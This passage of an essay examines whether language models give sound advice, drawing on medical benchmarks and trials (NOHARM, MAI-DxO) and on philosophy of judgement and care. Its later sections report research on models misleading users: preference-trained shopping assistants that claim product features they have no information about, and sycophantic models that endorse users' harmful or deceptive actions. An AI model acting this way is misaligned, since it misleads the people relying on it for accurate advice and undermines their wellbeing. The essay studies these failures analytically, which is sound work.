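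Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both higher than the rates for people. Their results on a particular scenario only weakly predicted people's results on it. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well it works.

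The participants were not ill. People with real symptoms can describe what they feel instead of relying on a written scenario, but they may be frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether users would benefit. A newer chatbot that asks better questions could reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, it would have to make clear which of its suggestions matters most and what to do about it.

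### Harm from what an answer leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice without relying on patients to describe their symptoms. The 2026 version of its benchmark, NOHARM, has 1,100 tasks, including 100 cases based on written questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case also has ten variants, with changes to details that should not affect the advice. Specialists checked the cases and added details where needed.

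The researchers then compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9 on how far its benefits outweighed its harms. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

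Twenty recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering gave advice with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing was worse, with that potential in 37% of cases, but many patients can see a doctor instead. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice as a complete plan, not how many patients were harmed.

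#### An answer with no false sentence

The benchmark's main score shows how serious an omission can be. It combines precision, P, the weighted share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, R, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Suppose a user has just mixed bleach and vinegar, and doctors have rated three actions as appropriate: leaving the room (severe if omitted), phoning a poison centre (moderate) and rinsing out the bucket later (mild). Two answers each leave out one action and recommend nothing inappropriate:

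| Omitted action | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinsing out the bucket | 1 | 32/33 = 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Leaving the room | 1 | 9/33 = 0.27 | 0.43 |

Every sentence in the second answer could be true, so a chatbot that reread it for false statements would find nothing wrong. An internal marker of truth would not reveal the problem either. To find the problem, the chatbot would have to work out what someone standing in the gas needs to do and notice that the answer doesn't mention it.

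The omissions do not seem to result from a failure to grasp meaning. General models scored higher when instructed to give complete recommendations, which suggests that they could have supplied some of the missing steps without the instruction. The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, so access to more text seems to have helped, although these tools also differ from general models in other ways.

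The scoring may explain part of the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the missing steps involved follow-up or counselling, which the models may not have treated as part of their task.

Missing information is also a less likely cause here than in the Oxford trial, since specialists had made sure that each case contained enough detail. Every model scored lower when a case included changes that specialists had judged irrelevant to the advice, so fitting advice to a person requires ignoring irrelevant facts about them as well as finding out relevant ones.

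### Stating a danger and recommending it anyway

One NOHARM case shows that a model can identify a risk without acting on it. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe (grade 3) reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Its answer included the relevant guidance to stop the drug after a grade 3 or 4 reaction.

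Gemini 2.5 Pro also called the reaction severe and advised warning the patient that another could be worse. Yet it recommended going ahead with the next infusion, at a slower rate and with other drugs given beforehand. It said doctors should stop the treatment if she had another reaction of grade 2 or higher, although the reaction she had already had was worse than grade 2.

The model had learned that such reactions can be a reason to stop, so the failure was not simple ignorance. It also used "grade 3", "recurrent" and "discontinue" in ways a doctor would recognise. It mentioned the patient's wishes and her supposed lack of alternatives, and may have given them too much weight. That would be an error in balancing considerations rather than in understanding them. The researchers chose this case to contrast a strong answer with a weak one, so it can't show how often models make this mistake.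 But it resembles the finding that models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model may be able to quote a guideline but fail to follow it when a patient's circumstances seem to favour an exception.

### Doctors using a model

Doctors should be better than the public at recognising good medical suggestions. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians in the US. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two using the internet and reference works but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked.

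Physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but they still scored lower than leading models working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. Including all its suggestions would have raised their plans' scores above the score for GPT-5.4's advice, so the physicians must have thought of some appropriate actions that the model missed.

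As in the Oxford trial, some of the model's good suggestions were missing from people's answers. Lack of medical knowledge is a less likely explanation here, because the participants were physicians. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, so some may have read its answers quickly. Others may have thought a step too obvious to write down, or had reasons to reject it. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they reflect only what the physicians wrote.

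The list of possible actions may also have favoured the models. Wu and colleagues compiled it by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations, which doctors then combined, checked and rated. A physician would presumably have got no credit for a sensible idea that was not on the list. This would not explain why physicians left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, but it is a reason to be cautious about the comparison between physicians and models working alone.

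### Models checking medical advice

Wu and colleagues also had models review the advice before scoring it. In some tests a model revised its own answer, in others a second model revised it, and in others one model combined several independent answers. Review did not always help, and the strength of the final reviewer mattered most. When the final reviewer and the number of models were the same, reviewing another model's answer gave results 2.6 percentage points better than self-review.

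This fits the evidence that a model tends to miss its own errors, but the advantage was small. A second model can add "leave the room" only if it generates that suggestion.

Models did much better at spotting clinical errors when they had the experts' list of actions. NOHARM's automatic grader used two Gemini models to decide which of the listed actions an answer included. Three physicians made 1,410 of the same decisions. The grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

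The grader could notice a missing action because doctors had already said that it belonged in the answer. A model reviewing its own advice usually has to work out for itself what a good answer would contain. Knowing which standard applies to this patient therefore seems harder for the model than comparing an answer with a standard.

### A system that asks questions

The Oxford trial and the bromide case both involved chatbots that could have asked for more information. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described a test of how well models do this. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations:

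1. The doctor or AI system gets two or three sentences about the patient, such as that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils.
2. It can ask questions, for example whether she has travelled recently, or order specific tests.
3. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file. It reveals a finding only in response to a suitable question or test, and refuses vague requests.
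4. The doctor or system eventually commits to a diagnosis, and another model compares it with the correct one.

The published cases often lacked the results of requested tests. At first the gatekeeper listed such results as unavailable, but this revealed which tests were irrelevant. The researchers then changed the gatekeeper to invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that could refute it. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks the work for consistency.

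The finished study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | Complex journal cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with reference materials, 22% without | 47% |

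MAI-DxO had to seek out the information it needed, so its success is evidence that language models can do more than respond to the information they are given. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, on why this matters: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

Most of this ability probably came from the underlying model rather than the panel of five. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the journal cases when given only a short instruction to ask questions and order tests. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9%, but the estimated cost of consultations and tests fell from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. With o3, the panel mainly helped by avoiding unnecessary tests.

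GPT-4o, also one of the models in the Oxford trial, diagnosed 49.3% of these much harder cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-4o could gather information when someone instructed it to and it got reliable answers. A chatbot's failure to ask why someone wants to replace chloride may therefore reflect its training or instructions, which developers can change, rather than a permanent limit.

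The simulation also removed most of the problems that Bean and colleagues found. The gatekeeper replied in clinical language and never forgot a symptom, misunderstood a question or withheld something embarrassing, and nobody had to act on the diagnosis. A score of 83% shows that the system can work out what to ask, but not that it can get a useful answer from a worried patient or persuade them to go to hospital.

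### Written cases and bodies

Text-trained systems outscored doctors on Microsoft's simulated consultations and on NOHARM's cases, even though doctors have felt pain, examined patients and seen treatments fail. This suggests that good judgement about advice doesn't require direct physical experience. A model trained on a vast medical literature may know far more about rare diseases than a generalist does, and on a written case this knowledge seems to matter more than physical experience.

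Given the same written findings, a model can reach the correct diagnosis more often than a doctor. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system needs sensorimotor grounding to make medical judgements from written findings, even if someone with a body had to feel a lump before anyone could record it.

In the simulation, physicians had to type requests and read the replies, just as the models did. A doctor who meets a patient can also press on their abdomen, hear that they are short of breath and see that they are in more pain than they admit. The result therefore shows only how doctors and models perform with text, and doesn't measure how much doctors miss when they can't see their patients.

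The physicians also scored low for simpler reasons. According to EconoTimes, each worked alone, without the specialist teams who would normally handle such difficult cases. The journal chooses unusual cases, and a model may have read some of them in training. Nori and colleagues tried to limit this by testing separately on the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training data ended. The system still did better than physicians on the emergency cases, which are less unusual.

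For someone at home, much of the information that made these results possible doesn't exist yet. Nobody has examined them or tested their blood, and they may not know which symptoms to mention. A camera or a home testing kit could supply some of the missing information, and a good question could supply more. The man who ate bromide, for example, knew what he was putting on his food, so a question could have revealed it without a sensor.

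Microsoft plans to study the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to The Express Tribune, the researchers will test how well it judges the urgency of cases in emergency waiting rooms. The 2024 models often misjudged urgency even when they were given complete information, and this system will have to get its information from the patients.

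## Whether judgement requires caring about the outcome

A system that correctly tells a patient to go to hospital might not care whether the patient survives. Some philosophers would say that such a system has only classified the case, not judged it, because judging requires having something at stake in being right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count motivation and value among their seven fault lines, but the philosophers John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith had already argued the point at length.

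### Computers that don't give a damn

In 1979, Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, retells his story about a woman whose pet rat took fright at a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. She sheepishly let the jeans down in public to free it. German has several words for "sheepish", with suggestions of being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator can choose the right one only by recognising that the incident was embarrassing, which requires a sense of self.

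If this was a prediction that computers would translate such stories badly, it was wrong. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that language models now seem to meet Haugeland's other requirements, such as common sense. They can work out that "it" in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" refers to the raincoat. But on Lemelin's reading of Haugeland, these abilities amount to understanding only in a being that cares, so a model that doesn't care isn't really reading. No performance could refute this version of the claim, so it also gives no reason to expect bad advice.

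Haugeland gave a more useful argument in the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006). A claim is about something only if it can be wrong in a way that depends on that thing. Scientists accept this risk by holding theories that rule out certain results and then running experiments that could produce them. Someone who didn't mind when theory and observation conflicted couldn't be a scientist. Minding usually means working to remove the conflict, but sometimes it means being prepared to give up the theory.

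An adviser whose cleaning tip has just made someone cough has to change the advice, but it isn't obvious that this takes caring rather than a reliable procedure for revision. Haugeland thought the difference between the two lay in responsibility. He held that people can refuse a rule on grounds of conscience, while a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program. He called the idea that conscience is just another high-priority rule "absurd", but said little about why. Chatbots now refuse many instructions because developers trained them to. Upbringing shapes human consciences too, so training doesn't by itself show that a refusal involves no responsibility.

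### Reckoning and judgement

Smith developed Haugeland's complaint in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* defines reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes one of Smith's examples, in which a computer is told to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer couldn't have understood the difference. It has no way to distinguish a particular stick from whatever is in the drive. A person who knew about the swap would defer to the world, meaning they would correct their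 idea of which stick was in the drive.

Smith's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Judging something requires holding one's representation of it to account against the thing itself.
2. This requires distinguishing how things appear from how they are, and giving priority to how they are.
3. A system can do this only if the difference matters to it.
4. Nothing matters to current AI systems.
5. Therefore, they reckon but do not judge.

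The argument depends mostly on its third premise. A program that sends its proofs to a checker and discards those that fail gives priority to something other than its own output, although nothing matters to it. Smith would presumably answer that the standard belongs to the people who built the program. That may be right, but the program still discards the failed proofs, regardless of whose standard it is.

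The fourth premise is hard to test because it isn't clear what caring consists of. Keer found it hard to tell whether Smith was describing a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees with Smith that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, though she presents this as her own view rather than a finding.

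*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's argument to ChatGPT with a formula in which a speaker's confidence in a claim p is μ(p | C ∩ B). C is the available content, and B is the speaker's own perspective, including preferences and emotions. The paper argues that ChatGPT has C but lacks both B and the notion of truth. Yet preferences seem to add nothing to the judgement that vinegar releases chlorine from bleach. They matter more when someone asks whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, but then the preferences that count are mainly those of the person asking.

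Smith describes judgement as a standard people should aspire to, and people often fall short of it. Comparing a model with that standard therefore doesn't show whether a neighbour would give better advice than the model. Smith reasonably fears that people will rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement, but acting on that fear would require a way to tell which situations those are.

### Who answers for the advice

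On another view, what models lack is accountability. Someone who tells a neighbour that two cleaning products are safe together takes on a commitment. The neighbour can ask for reasons, expect a retraction if the claim is false, and blame the speaker for any injury. In Robert Brandom's theory of meaning, taking on such commitments is part of asserting something.

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that language models have no beliefs that could be right or wrong for the models themselves, and that even consciousness wouldn't give them such beliefs. Krzanowski compares the models to a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. That person is conscious and acts on purpose, but makes no claim.

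Floridi and colleagues think models exploit meanings that people have already grounded. They conclude that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it could defend. In their view, the designers, operators and users are responsible for the output, and the person who operates the system and interprets its answer is epistemically responsible for the claim. They add that this is why a model can't literally lie.

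This is a fair account of who can be held to a claim today, but it puts a heavy burden on people who ask for advice, usually because they don't know the answer. A user who has never heard of chloramine, a toxic gas that forms when bleach and ammonia mix, can't check whether the chatbot should have mentioned it. The chatbot's designers are better able to check, and they can be held responsible for it even if it has no commitments, just as a manufacturer can be held responsible for a faulty thermometer.

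Accountability improves advice mainly by giving a person or company a reason to find and correct errors. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) cites Haugeland to argue that people should not trust software with life-and-death decisions, but doctors use thermometers to make such decisions, and thermometers aren't accountable either.

Software may also be capable of a thinner kind of commitment. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses SmartCredit, an imagined system that rates a borrower called Lucie as high risk. Following the philosopher Scott Soames, the book distinguishes representing Lucie as high risk from taking a stand that she is, just as someone can imagine something as red without believing that it is. It then looks to the function of SmartCredit's output to explain what would make that output a stand. A chatbot's outputs differ in a similar way. If a character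 in its story says that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, the chatbot has no reason to correct the line. If the chatbot says so in reply to a question about cleaning, it should withdraw the claim when someone points out the danger. A model that reliably treats the two cases differently has something that works like commitment, even if nobody can blame it.

### Is ChatGPT a bullshitter?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination", which suggests that the model has misperceived something. On this account, the same process produces ChatGPT's true and false statements, and its purpose is to produce text that resembles human writing.

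"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) calls speech "soft bullshit" if the speaker is indifferent to truth, and "hard bullshit" if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what they are up to. The paper concludes that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions, which the paper considers more debatable.

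One objection to calling ChatGPT's statements bullshit is that indifference is an attitude. A photocopier doesn't care whether a document is true, but nobody calls its copies bullshit. Hicks and colleagues can reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, but that definition is too broad because it also covers a pocket calculator. We trust the calculator because its design makes its answers depend on the right sums. The charge against ChatGPT is therefore serious only if its statements don't depend on the truth, and post-training on accuracy and checkable answers makes that failure less likely.

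#### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. They compared the probability that a model privately gave to a claim, measured with a multiple-choice question, with what it told the user. Their index is:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's probabilities and its yes-or-no statements. The table uses invented figures for three chatbots that say whether four descalers are safe on marble:

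| Probability that the descaler is safe | Honest chatbot | Lying chatbot | Indifferent chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| **Index** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The honest chatbot and the liar get the same low score on the index because what each says depends on what it takes to be true. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model is honest.

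Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training on human-style preferences. The index nearly doubled from about 0.38. When the assistants had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from about 21% to about 85%. The multiple-choice answers changed much less, so the training had mostly weakened the link between what the models represented and what they said. Simulated customers were also more satisfied after the training.

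This result supports Hicks and colleagues' charge that these models are indifferent to truth, but it undermines their explanation. If the indifference came simply from learning to imitate text, it should have been just as strong before the preference training. The result also depends on what the raters rewarded. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues showed raters simulated consequences of the advice before asking them to score it, and models trained on those scores misled users less.

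### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is easy to spot when a model abandons a correct fact, but harder to spot when someone asks whether they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all the selected posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in about half of the cases.

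Reddit users may be harsher than a fair judge would be, so disagreeing with them isn't always a mistake. An earlier study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), largely avoids this problem by giving models both sides of the same moral conflict in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong, so their answers depended on who was asking, whatever the right verdict was.

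Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In some, participants read about a conflict and a chatbot's response. In another, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. A single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards and did not track whether any friendships ended.

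#### A rival diagnosis

These results suggest a different explanation for bad advice from the one that critics of ungrounded models give. If people prefer answers that take their side, training on their ratings will make such answers more common, whether or not they help the user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that existing preference data favoured sycophantic answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings.

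The shopping experiment separates the two diagnoses especially well. Preference training didn't change how much contact the models had with the world, but afterwards their statements depended much less on their own estimates of what was true. A reward for approval can explain that change, while lack of grounding can't. The reward also explains why a model might give flattering advice on subjects it can otherwise answer accurately.

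Someone who thinks judgement requires caring can reply that this is what we should expect from a system that doesn't care. It will behave however the reward trains it to, while a person who cared about the customer would resist. Some people do resist, which makes them valuable advisers. But incentives strongly affect people too, which is why employers pay commission on sales. Caring may protect an adviser against a bad incentive, but it may not be the only way to get good advice.

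### Real attitudes and dispassionate advisers

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models do have attitudes. As Millière and Buckner describe the argument, it starts from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. People are normally good at recognising when someone has answered a question, so they have good reason to take this observation literally. But answering makes sense as an action only if the speaker has beliefs and intentions. The reasons to think a chatbot answers questions are therefore also reasons to think it has beliefs and intentions.

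A critic can reject the argument's first step by saying that chatbots answer questions only in the sense that a search engine does. Millière and Buckner also report that Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that models have stable beliefs, because the models' answers vary so much between prompts. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, their conclusion doesn't provide what Haugeland and Smith were looking for, because a model with real desires might want the user's approval rather than the user's good.

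Others accept that models don't care but deny that this matters. A surgeon may operate better without strong feelings about the patient, and many hospitals discourage doctors from treating their own families. Smith agrees in part, since dispassionate thought is part of his definition of judgement. Mitchell explains that Smith meant thought that is fair and open-minded but still committed to the world. A surgeon who feels nothing for a patient still has that commitment.

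The effect of commitment is clearest when nobody has asked the right question. Suppose a user wants help writing a cheerful message to their landlord and mentions that the new boiler gives everyone in the flat a headache. An adviser concerned only with the task would write the message, while one concerned with the people would warn that the boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide and that everyone should get out and call for help. The second adviser has to give weight to people's safety without being told to, but it isn't clear that this requires a feeling.

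### Training care as a value

Developers now try to train something like this. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of intended model behaviour around five values, including care and harm minimization. It wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

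All of this describes conduct, so a model could satisfy it without feeling anything. It also conflicts with sycophancy, since telling someone they were right may foreseeably lead them not to apologise. But writing a value down doesn't train a model to have it. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document and that it was exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that in many of its new examples several considerations already settle the answer. Such examples are little help with cases where, say, kindness and honesty conflict.

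### Telling functional care from its imitation

A model has functional care if the expected effect on the person reliably guides what it does, even when approval or the literal request points the other way. David Chalmers, whose proposal Millière and Buckner discuss, suggests looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which play some of the roles of belief and desire without sharing everything about the human versions. Functional care could be one of these. An imitation would consist of caring language that appears where such language usually appears. The two would look alike in most conversations, so researchers need cases that separate them:

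| Situation | Functional care | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| A user says they always mix bleach and vinegar and hopes to hear that it's fine | Warns them, even though they will be annoyed | Praises their experience |
| A user asks about stain removal and mentions wheezing | Asks about the wheezing and any fumes | Offers sympathy, then the stain recipe |
| A user objects to a correct warning | Explains it differently but keeps it | Apologises and withdraws it |
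| Another program requests the advice, and no person will rate it | Gives the same warning | May leave the warning out |

Behaviour in these cases wouldn't be conclusive, because developers could train a model on all of them. Researchers would need new cases, and could also look for an internal state that represents harm to the user. If changing that state changed the advice appropriately, as changing a square in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, the model would be using the state rather than just producing words of concern. I know of no reason why a model trained on text couldn't pass such a test, but the results on sycophancy suggest that many recent models would fail several of the original cases.

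The quality of advice depends on this difference, because an imitation of care fails when the user most needs to hear something unwelcome. It's much harder to see how the quality could depend on whether functional care comes with any feeling. If two advisers ask the same questions and give the same warnings in every situation, including new ones, their advice is equally good. Haugeland and Smith could still say that only one of them exercises judgement. Someone recently bereaved who asks whether to sell the family home may also reasonably prefer advice from a friend who will be sorry if it turns out badly.
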